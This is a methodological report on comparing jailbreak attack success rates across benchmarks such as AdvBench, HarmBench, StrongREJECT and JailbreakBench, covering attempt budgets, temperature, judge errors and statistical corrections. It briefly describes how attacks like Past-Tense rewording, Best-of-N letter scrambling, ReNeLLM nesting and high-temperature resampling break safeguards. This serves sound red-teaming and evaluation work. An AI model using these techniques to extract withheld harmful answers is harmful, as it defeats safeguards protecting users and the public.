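# Comparing attack success rates across jailbreak benchmarks and test setups

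## What an attack success rate measures and what can change it

A jailbreak is an input, or a procedure for making inputs, that gets an AI model to give an answer its safeguards should withhold. Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which a judge counts the attack as a success. They use ASR to rank attacks and to argue that one model is safer than another.

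*Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack, QueryAttack, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4 on 82.2% of requests from the AdvBench set. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports a rate of 88.0% for its attack, Past-Tense, against GPT-4o on requests from the JailbreakBench set. The 5.8-point difference does not show that Past-Tense is the stronger attack, because the two tests used different models and different requests.

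### From a request to a rate

A test starts with a request, which is a single harmful question or instruction in its original form. The attack rewrites the request and sends the new version to the target, which is the model plus its system prompt, filters and generation settings. A judge then labels the target's answer a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (for instance, "success if the answer contains none of these refusal phrases") or another language model.

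The Past-Tense test used 100 requests. A helper model reworded each request, GPT-4o answered it, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer was unsafe. If it wasn't, the attack could try again with a new rewording, up to 20 in all. A request counted as broken if any of its rewordings produced an unsafe answer, and 88 of the 100 did.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common form of the calculation as

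$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of requests, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th request, *y<sub>it</sub>* is the target's response on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge's label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *K<sub>i</sub>* is the number of responses the attack used on that request, which is at most the attempt budget *K* and is smaller when the attack stops early. The bold 1 equals one if any of those responses was labeled a success and zero otherwise. The result is a one-shot rate when *K* = 1 and a best-of-*K* rate when *K* is larger.

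The formula counts requests, not responses. Suppose an attack gets four responses to each of five requests, and the judge marks 3, 1, 0, 0 and 1 of them as successful. Five of the 20 responses succeeded, or 25%, but the ASR is 60% because three of the five requests had at least one successful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, since it suggests a fraction of attacks when the figure is normally a fraction of attack goals.

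Some papers divide by something other than the number of requests. The QueryAttack formula, for example, divides by the number of responses. The two versions agree if every request gets exactly one response, but otherwise they can differ widely, as in the example above.

### Why the 5.8 points do not rank the attacks

The two tests have little in common beyond the company that made the targets and the use of GPT-4 as a judge.

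| | QueryAttack | Past-Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 82.2% | 88.0% |
| Requests | 520, AdvBench | 100, JailbreakBench |
| Target | GPT-4 (the 1106 preview version) | GPT-4o |
| Target temperature (randomness of the output) | 0 | 1 |
| Chances per request | One template style, the one with the highest rate | Up to 20 rewordings |
| Judge | GPT-4, scoring harm from 1 to 5 after disclaimers come out | GPT-4, yes or no |
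| Success criterion | A score of 5 | At least one unsafe answer |

Both papers also report results with some of these choices changed, and the changes affect which attack scores higher. QueryAttack scored 90.6% against GPT-4o, the model Past-Tense targeted, which would put it ahead of Past-Tense's 88%. Zou and colleagues also ran a version of QueryAttack with no restriction on template style, which reached 93.8% on GPT-4. Past-Tense drops from 88% to 57% with one attempt instead of 20. With 20 attempts, it scores 65% when Llama-3 70B is the judge and 73% with a rule-based judge. It scores 100% on 50 AdvBench requests with 100 restarts.

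Either attack can rank higher depending on which of these numbers are compared. None of the pairings is a fair comparison, because each removes only one of the differences between the setups. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-ran both attacks, matching each original paper's settings as closely as they could, and got 84.0% for QueryAttack and 83.9% for Past-Tense. The gap disappeared, but this does not show that the attacks are equally strong, because the two setups still differed from each other. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues show the two original figures side by side with the label "not directly comparable".

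### The parts of a setup

In this report, a setup is the full set of choices behind a rate: the requests, the attack configuration, the attempt budget, the target's settings, the judge and the success criterion. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, uses a similar list (model, attack, defense, dataset and judge) and treats two results as directly comparable only when all the components and their relevant settings match. Few pairs of papers would meet this standard, but it is still the right place to start because every item on the list can change a rate by more than the gaps that papers report as progress.

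An attack success rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, reports the share of unsafe responses by type of harm. Before any attack, it was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. With the same models giving the same answers, a test set split evenly between the two would show a rate of about 10.9%, while one with nine violent-crime requests for every sexual-content request would show 3.4%. Under attack, the rates for different types of harm were closer together, ranging from 14.78% to 22.66%.

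The same attack can be run in different configurations, which can change its success rate. Many attacks use a second language model to do the rewriting, and Hong and colleagues found that replacing only this helper changed one attack's rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%. The published number often comes from the best of several variants. QueryAttack's 82.2%, for example, comes from the template style that did best against the model being tested. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes comparing the best variant's rate with the mean over all variants, which would show whether the headline number is typical of the attack or an extreme.

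The target's settings can also change the ASR, even when they seem minor. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing only the maximum number of tokens (word pieces) the target may generate could change the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of the time. Earlier papers had not standardized this limit.

Software is a less visible source of difference. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the public code of safety benchmarks on jailbreaks and two related topics, released between late 2022 and late 2024. Only 39% of the repositories ran without changes. Anyone using one of the others has to repair the code first, and two teams may repair it differently but report results under the same benchmark's name. Chu and colleagues raise this as a risk to comparability but do not measure how much it changes the rates.

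### Four benchmarks and what became of them

Most jailbreak papers take their requests or their judge from a few public benchmarks, the oldest of which date from 2023 and 2024.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, the first of these benchmarks, when adversarial benchmarks mostly aimed at fooling a model on a specific task, such as telling whether a review is positive. AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions and a loose success criterion, which is that the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. It is still widely used despite known faults, including duplicates. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, 23 had their reference result on AdvBench and seven on JailbreakBench, but they only considered papers that used one of the two, so these counts don't represent the whole field. Nguyen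 and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used a 50-request subset that earlier researchers had picked to remove near-copies, so a result reported on AdvBench may come from all 520 requests or from only 50.

HarmBench followed in February 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack worked best. They built a larger set of 510 behaviors, 110 of them involving images, with a fixed pipeline, a fixed output length and a trained classifier as judge. They used it to test 18 attacks against 33 targets and defenses. People now often use parts of HarmBench separately. Hong and colleagues, for example, built a 100-request sample from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a third source, and used the HarmBench classifier as one of three judges.

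In the same month, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) addressed a different problem. Papers were reporting success rates near 100%, but many of the "successes" were useless answers. Souly and colleagues wrote requests that a model can satisfy only with specific harmful information, and built an automatic evaluator that scores how useful the answer is. They also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, which helps explain the useless answers. Researchers have since used the scoring instructions more widely than the original evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues gave the instructions to a newer model, Qwen3-30B, and noted that the accuracy checks on the original evaluator do not apply to theirs.

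In *JailbreakBench*, the last of the four, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that papers computed costs and success rates in incomparable ways and often withheld the prompts needed to check them. They published 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 100 harmless ones on matching topics (to catch models that refuse everything), an archive of attack prompts and responses, and a leaderboard. They compared six judges with human labels before choosing one. Eighteen of JailbreakBench's requests come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, so success rates on different benchmarks may be based partly on the same requests.

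Later papers reuse parts of all four projects, but using the same requests standardizes only one part of the setup. Two papers that use JailbreakBench can still differ in the number of attempts, the temperature and the judge.

### Three questions behind one number

People bring at least three questions to a table of success rates, and each needs different evidence.

To compare the strength of attacks, a test should change only the attack. Even then, the result applies only to the targets tested. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the strongest of 16 attacks against GPT-5.2 was not the strongest against Claude Sonnet 4.

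To compare how safe models are, researchers run the same attacks on each one. The average rate across attacks can hide a weakness to one of them. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time on average, but 41.8% of the time under one attack. A low rate can also mean that the model did not understand the rewritten request. The small model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of requests when asked directly, but to only 24.8% on average after an attack had disguised them. This drop does not mean the model became safer, since Hong and colleagues show cases where a model answered the plain request but could not make sense of the disguised one. The rate without an attack therefore belongs next to the rate with one. For GPT-4o, the rate was 1% without an attack and 88% with Past-Tense, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the harmful answers.

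The third question is whether a new result is unusual. If a developer reports that an attack succeeds on 30% of requests against its new model, judging whether that rate is low takes more than a single comparison. It requires a reference distribution, which is the spread of rates found by studies of the same kind. The obvious way to get one is to pool published rates.

The QueryAttack and Past-Tense figures alone are not enough to answer any of the three questions. Saying that 88.0 is larger than 82.2 accurately describes the results of two experiments. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from evaluative claims, such as "this attack is better", which require both rates to be accurate measurements of comparable quantities.

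### Pooling, and two kinds of difference

Pooling studies means combining their results into one estimate, usually a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise studies. Whether that average is meaningful depends on why the studies disagree.

Part of any disagreement between two attack success rates is sampling error, because each test uses a limited number of requests and another draw from the same source would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points, for 88% on 100 requests. For 82.2% on 520 requests it is about 1.7 points. (No whole number of successes out of 520 gives the published 82.18%, but the true count hardly matters here.) The standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, which puts a 95% interval for the 5.8-point gap at roughly −1.4 to 13.0. This interval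 includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance even if the two setups were identical.

The rest is heterogeneity, meaning the studies have different true rates because they tested different things. Testing more requests reduces sampling error, and with 10,000 requests the 3.2 points would shrink to about 0.3. That would not close the gap between 57% with one attempt and 88% with twenty, because those are different quantities and a larger sample only measures each more precisely.

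A meta-analysis from another field shows how this affects a pooled figure. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* combined 39 studies and found an average of 63.7% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 67%. That interval is narrow because it describes only the uncertainty in the average. An estimated 91.5% of the variation between the studies was not due to sampling error, and the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the true rate in a new study of the same kind, ran from about 30% to 92%. A new study that found 45% would therefore be ordinary, even though it would fall far outside the confidence interval.

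## Check that the rates estimate the same quantity

A success rate from 100 requests estimates the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from some wider population. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that anyone who ranks attacks or models by their success rates is comparing estimands, with the rates as evidence. In their medical analogy, comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the standard treatment does not show which treatment is better, however many patients take part.

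To define the estimand, they ask for a threat model with three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. The request distribution specifies which harmful requests matter and how common each kind is. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can do, such as whether the attack has access to the target's weights. A further choice, which they call aggregation, is how to turn the results of several attempts into one verdict per request.

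A comparison must also meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands would answer the question if both were known exactly. The survival comparison fails this condition. Measurement validity means that the judge and the test set measure those estimands accurately, which isn't the case if the judge mistakes refusals for compliance. Both conditions can be met with different procedures. For example, testing a chatbot for toxic speech in Canada requires one definition of toxicity but different tools for English and French.

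Coherence is the easier test because it needs only a clear account of how each team computed its rate, though even that can be hard to get. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the released code often leaves out the calculation.

### One response against 392

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the request unchanged and varies the target model's decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an earlier attack that adds an optimized string to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

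The two attacks had very different numbers of chances to succeed on each request. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking response, and the judge labeled that one. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran this kind of selection, using the scoring model instead of the judge to pick the response lowered the rate only modestly, so 0.89 is close to a best-of-392 rate. GCG spent 500 optimization steps on each request, but the target then produced only one response to the final prompt, so 0.31 is a one-shot rate.

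A short calculation shows how much 392 chances are worth. Let *p* be the probability that a single response to a request succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99<sup>392</sup>, or about 2%. A request that the target handles safely 99 times out of 100 would still count as broken 98% of the time. If every request had the same *p*, a value of about 0.6% would produce a best-of-392 rate of 0.89.

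We can't conclude from these figures that GCG is the better attack, because they don't include its success rate with 392 attempts. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 intermediate strings that GCG produced for each request and counting the attack on that request as successful if any of them worked.

Besides the number of attempts, definitions differ in whether an attack may use a different prompt for each request or must use one prompt for the whole set. Suppose that in a set of 100 requests, one template breaks the first 50 and another breaks the other 50. The best single template scores 50%, but the rate is 100% if a success with either template counts. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for both quantities, so readers can't tell from the label which one a paper reports.

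| Quantity | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of requests that a single response breaks |
| Best of *K* | Share that at least one of *K* responses breaks |
| Any of several prompts or settings | Share that at least one prompt or setting breaks |
| Best single prompt, new requests | Rate of one prompt on requests that played no part in choosing it |
| Best single prompt, same requests | Rate of one prompt on the requests used to choose it |
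| All of *k* | Share on which every one of *k* tries succeeds |

QueryAttack's 82.2% is a "best single prompt, same requests" rate. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results tends to raise such a rate, and to raise it more when there are more prompts to choose from.

### Why the average one-shot rate is not enough

Putting a published one-shot rate into the formula as *p* does not give the best-of-*K* rate, because the formula applies to a single request and an ASR is an average over many requests.

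Two targets with the same one-shot rate of 20% can have different best-of-10 rates. If every request to the first target has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its best-of-10 rate is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. If a fifth of the requests to the second target always succeed and the rest never do, its best-of-10 rate is still 20%.

For a given average one-shot success rate, repeated attempts help most when all requests are equally hard and not at all when each request either always succeeds or always fails. If attempts are independent, a one-shot rate of *m* is therefore compatible with any best-of-*K* rate between *m* and 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

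Past-Tense reports a success rate of 57% with one attempt per request and 88% with 20. If all requests had been equally hard, 20 attempts would have broken nearly all of them, and if each request had either always succeeded or always failed, the rate would have stayed at 57%. From the 88% alone, a reader could infer only that the one-attempt rate lies between about 10% and 88%.

Requests differ in how hard they are to jailbreak, and these differences are partly shared across models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that keeps making random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, until one version works. They ranked requests by how many tries each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. How fast a success rate grows with more attempts therefore depends partly on which requests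 are in the test set.

### What temperature does

Variation between requests also explains a puzzling result about temperature. Huang and colleagues reported that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 requests, but drew 49 responses per request under every setting so they could compute both a one-shot and a best-of-49 rate for each setting.

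On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 across settings, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests had a lower estimated chance of success on any one attempt, but others went from practically zero to a small positive chance. These shifts roughly cancelled in the one-shot average but not over 49 attempts, because raising a request's chance per attempt from 0 to 0.05 raises its chance of succeeding at least once from 0 to 92%.

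Suppose that at low temperature a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do. At high temperature, half succeed with probability 0.36 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.04. The one-shot success rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate is 20% at low temperature and 93% at high temperature.

On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate did rise noticeably with temperature. Temperature can therefore matter for a single response too, and the finding for the 13B model should not be generalized. A claim like "this model is more vulnerable at temperature 1" still needs to state the number of attempts allowed.

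Randomness can also come from the prompts. When Hughes and colleagues lowered the target model's temperature from 1 to 0, the success rate of the text version of their attack fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Random changes to the request still produced different responses, so repeated attempts can raise the success rate even when a paper reports temperature 0.

### Asking the same question 50 times

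If repeated sampling can raise success rates so much, an elaborate attack with a large budget should have to beat simply repeating the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from a 2024 study in which Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 attacks. That study gave most attacks about 50 chances per request but scored the unmodified requests on a single response, which produced a baseline of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat.

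Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best attack in the original comparison had scored 88%, with a margin of 4 percentage points, and most of the others scored below 60% on Llama 2.

The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. Some requests in the test set are not really harmful, which helps the baseline, and drawing 50 samples gives a judge 50 chances to wrongly count a response as a success. The 7B model is the one whose one-shot rate rose with temperature, so part of the 0.83 probably comes from the temperature of 2.0 itself.

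Resending the same request worked much less well when Hughes and colleagues tested newer models. On the three models they highlight, with 500 text attempts at temperature 1, their random changes succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the originals did. The 0.83 therefore doesn't show that jailbreaks in general add nothing to resampling, but it is evidence that a best-of-50 rate means little without the success rate of 50 unmodified attempts on the same target.

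### Rankings that change with the budget

One remedy is to give every attack the same number of chances. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) re-tested 11 attacks this way in *Fair ASR*, limiting the number of target calls, or responses the target generates. Refusals, blocked responses and responses an attack uses to warm up all count toward the limit, as does each response when one API request returns several. Testing of a request stops at the first success. *Fair ASR* reports the rate at every budget up to 100 target calls and separately counts calls to the helper models that write the prompts.

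TAP uses a helper model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts. On 200 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B, it had a higher success rate than BoN after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%), but BoN had the higher rate after 100 calls (96.0% vs. 91.5%). A paper could therefore truthfully report either attack as more successful by choosing how many calls to allow.

The evidence for TAP's early lead is stronger than the evidence for BoN's later one. If we treat the two rates as independent samples, the 95% interval for TAP's 17-point lead is about 7 to 27 points, while the interval for BoN's 4.5-point lead is about −0.2 to 9.2, which includes zero. He et al. resampled the requests 2,000 times and found that the curves kept their general shape, but they warn against ranking attacks by small gaps at a single budget. Their intervals also leave out the variation from rerunning a randomized attack.

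Averages over five target models, on JailbreakBench requests, show the same pattern more broadly:

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | BoN | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

PAIR, which has a helper model revise the prompt after each failure, ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. But ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in another task, ranked first at every call budget. Whether BoN overtakes TAP also depends on the target. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, with 85.0% to BoN's 54.5%.

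Attacks allowed the same number of target calls can still differ in how many helper calls they make. To break 60% of JailbreakBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and an average of 17.5 helper calls per request, while PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and about 7 helper calls. He and colleagues chose to count target calls because every prompt-based attack must make them, outsiders can count them, and providers limit them. This choice suits a threat model in which access to the target is scarce. If the attacker is limited mainly by computing power, a different budget would be more appropriate and could change the ranking.

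### Requiring success every time

A best-of-*K* rate suits an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can discard the failures. Someone who wants a prompt that works reliably needs a rate that counts a request as a success only if every try succeeds. If each independent try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries succeed with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the expected rate is the average of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> over requests.

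The two targets from the earlier example both have a one-shot rate of 20%, but their all-of-10 rates differ greatly. When every request has *p* = 0.2, the chance of ten successes in ten tries is about one in ten million. When a fifth of requests always succeed, the all-of-10 rate is 20%. The target with *p* = 0.2 on every request therefore looks far stronger than the other under all-of-10, although it looks weaker under best-of-10.

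Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter success rate, CAS-eval, which counts a jailbreak only if all *k* verdicts on it are "harmful". Their abstract reports drops of up to 30 points when a jailbreak has to succeed more than once. In the detailed results for CAS-eval, going from one verdict to ten lowered rates by 12 to 24 points. PAIR's rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. These figures are rough because Monteuuis et al. mention an evaluation set of only ten prompts.

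However, the drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, and they attribute it to randomness in the judge alone. CAS-eval as they ran it therefore measured how often the judge gave conflicting verdicts on the same response, and did not test whether the target would comply again.

Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and sent each of them another 100 times at temperature 1. Depending on the model, the prompts produced harmful responses only 15% to 46% of the time. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. BoN reached a 78% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 attempts per request, but this therefore does not mean that an attacker would have reliable prompts for 78% of requests.

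### Predicting one budget from another

The spread of *p* across requests links the budgets, so an estimate of that spread should allow conversion from one to another. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts for any single request. The average over a test set falls much more slowly, and often looks like a power law, because a few requests have tiny success probabilities. The paper traces the shape of the curve to how many requests have *p* close to 0.

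Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Depending on the parameters, it can bunch requests around one value or pile them up at both ends. Averaging the chance of failure over this distribution gives

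$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The approximation holds for large *K*. A small α means that many requests sit near zero, so the share of unbroken requests falls slowly as attempts are added.

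To use the method, a tester makes several attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. With only one attempt per request, the tester can estimate the average, α/(α + β), but not the spread. The version that worked best multiplies the observed share of requests still unbroken after *r* attempts by (*r*/*K*)<sup>α</sup>.

Feng and colleagues tested the beta method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, was off by 12.04 points because it predicts a rate of zero for any request with no successes so far. A request with *p* = 0.005 has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but is almost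 certain to have at least one in 1,000. The beta method was still off by about 6 points for one of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge.

A beta distribution with α ≈ 0.44 and β ≈ 0.33 fits both Past-Tense figures, 57% at one attempt and 88% at 20. It predicts 78% at five attempts and 94% at 100. The five-attempt prediction is safer because it lies between two observed values. The fit doesn't test whether the beta shape is right, because two parameters are enough to match two points exactly.

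### Where the prediction fails

There is evidence that the beta shape, though convenient, is somewhat wrong. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran up to 10,000 variants of each of 400 AdvBench requests against two Qwen2.5 models. The exponent on *K* rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, whereas the beta model implies that it should settle at a constant. A model in which *p* is roughly log-normal, so that fewer requests have *p* extremely close to zero, predicted the later results better. Its typical error in the share of unbroken requests was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta model on the two targets.

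This matters little for most comparisons of success rates. When 2% of requests remain unbroken, a factor-of-two error in that share moves the ASR by only one or two points. But it matters a great deal for a claim about how many attempts would break the last request. Biroli also shows that the end of the curve in a finite test set depends on the single hardest request, so extrapolating that far describes only one item in the benchmark. The experiments used open models of modest size and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so the exact error factors may not apply to other attacks.

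A more common obstacle is that attempts are not interchangeable. Both models assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the same process. PAIR and TAP adapt to earlier responses, so their tenth attempt differs in kind from their first, and Biroli explicitly excludes iterative attacks. At temperature 0, an attack with a fixed list of templates has nothing new to try after using each one once, so He and colleagues report CodeAttack, which has eight templates, at eight calls and no further.

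Even for random attacks, "100 attempts" can mean one response to each of 100 variants of a request or ten responses to each of ten variants. In Biroli's model, the two are nearly equivalent only when there are few responses per variant, because further responses to an unpromising variant add little to the chance of success.

A fitted α and β are also specific to one combination of attack, target, judge and request set. Feng and colleagues warn that the values may change with different requests. Using a curve fitted to one paper's data to convert another paper's rate would assume away the differences the comparison is supposed to examine.

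### When to convert and when to keep rates apart

Converting a study's attack success rate to a common attempt budget is justified when the study's own data show how the rate grows with the number of attempts. How far the rate can be converted depends on the data published.

| Available data | What to do |
|---|---|
| Rate at the common budget, or the full curve | Use the observed rate |
| Successes out of *r* independent attempts for each request, common budget at most *r* | Calculate the rate from the counts |
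| The same counts, with *r* of at least 2 and a larger common budget | Predict with a beta model and mark the result as a prediction |
| Rates at two budgets, independent attempts | Interpolate between them, but do not extrapolate far |
| One overall rate | Keep it apart, or give only the range of possible values |
| Attack that learns from responses, without a published curve | Keep it apart |

For the second row, a request with *c* successes in *r* attempts has an estimated best-of-*K* probability of

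$$1-\binom{r-c}{K}\Big/\binom{r}{K}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of *K* of the recorded attempts includes a success. Two successes in ten attempts give 78% for a budget of five. The average over requests is the converted ASR, with no assumption about the shape of the spread. For predictions beyond the data, a tenfold increase is a reasonable limit, since that is the step from 100 to 1,000 attempts on which Feng and colleagues report their main test.

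By this rule, Generation Exploitation's 0.89 should not be compared with GCG's 0.31, because the published rates do not show how GCG's rate would grow with more attempts. QueryAttack reports a single template style at temperature 0, so Past-Tense's published one-shot rate of 57% is a better match for it than Past-Tense's 88%. The two setups still differ in other ways.

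## Check the judge and correct for its errors

The comparisons so far all assume that the judge's labels are correct. A judge can count a harmless answer as a success or miss a harmful one, and either mistake changes the attack success rate even when the target's responses stay the same.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both mistakes on 596 responses from the set that the HarmBench team used to validate its classifier. Three people had labeled each response, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. The published results for the HarmBench classifier imply these counts:

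| | Judge says success | Judge says failure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans say success | 263 | 7 |
| Humans say failure | 52 | 274 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, here 263 of 270, or 97.4%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge labels as successes, here 52 of 326, or 16%. Precision is the share of the judge's success labels that are correct, here 263 of 315, or 83.5%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here about 90%.

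Papers sometimes calculate false positive and false negative rates with other denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are 10 and 26 responses divided by all 270. Together with the paper's precision of 94.4%, these counts imply that only about 75 of the responses were truly failed attacks, so the FPR as defined above is about 13%.

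Gao also tested three small general-purpose models, giving each a short instruction to say whether the response complied with the harmful request. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | TPR (recall) | FPR | Success rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 36.2% |
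| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The rate was 45.3% by the human labels, but a paper could have reported anything from 3% to 53% for the same responses, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the instruction, and the three models are weak by current standards, so their recall is poor evidence of how stronger judges would perform. The classifier had an advantage because the data came from its own validation set.

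Stronger judges still make mistakes on hard cases. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ten harmful responses that another judge had confidently missed, and each caught only one. Among responses that the other judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones. These responses were unusually hard to judge, so the figures are not error rates for an ordinary test.

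### From the true rate to the reported rate and back

Let α be the true success rate. The judge counts a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the real failures, so on average it reports

$$\mathrm{E(ASR)} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Moving the FPR to the left side and dividing gives the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

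Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. It requires the judge to do better than guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first formula to show that two success rates may not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both targets. In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each target, and the judge is 80% accurate on both.

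| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Corrected rate | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 |

Target B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Correcting for those mistakes removes the gap, but this requires the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on each target, which can't be worked out from the 80% accuracy figure alone.

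A judge inflates the attack success rate when the true rate α is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and deflates it when α is above. At this threshold, which is 0.40 for target A and 0.75 for target B, false positives and false negatives cancel. In tests of well-defended models, the true rate is usually below the threshold. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would turn a true rate of 1% into a reported rate of about 6%.

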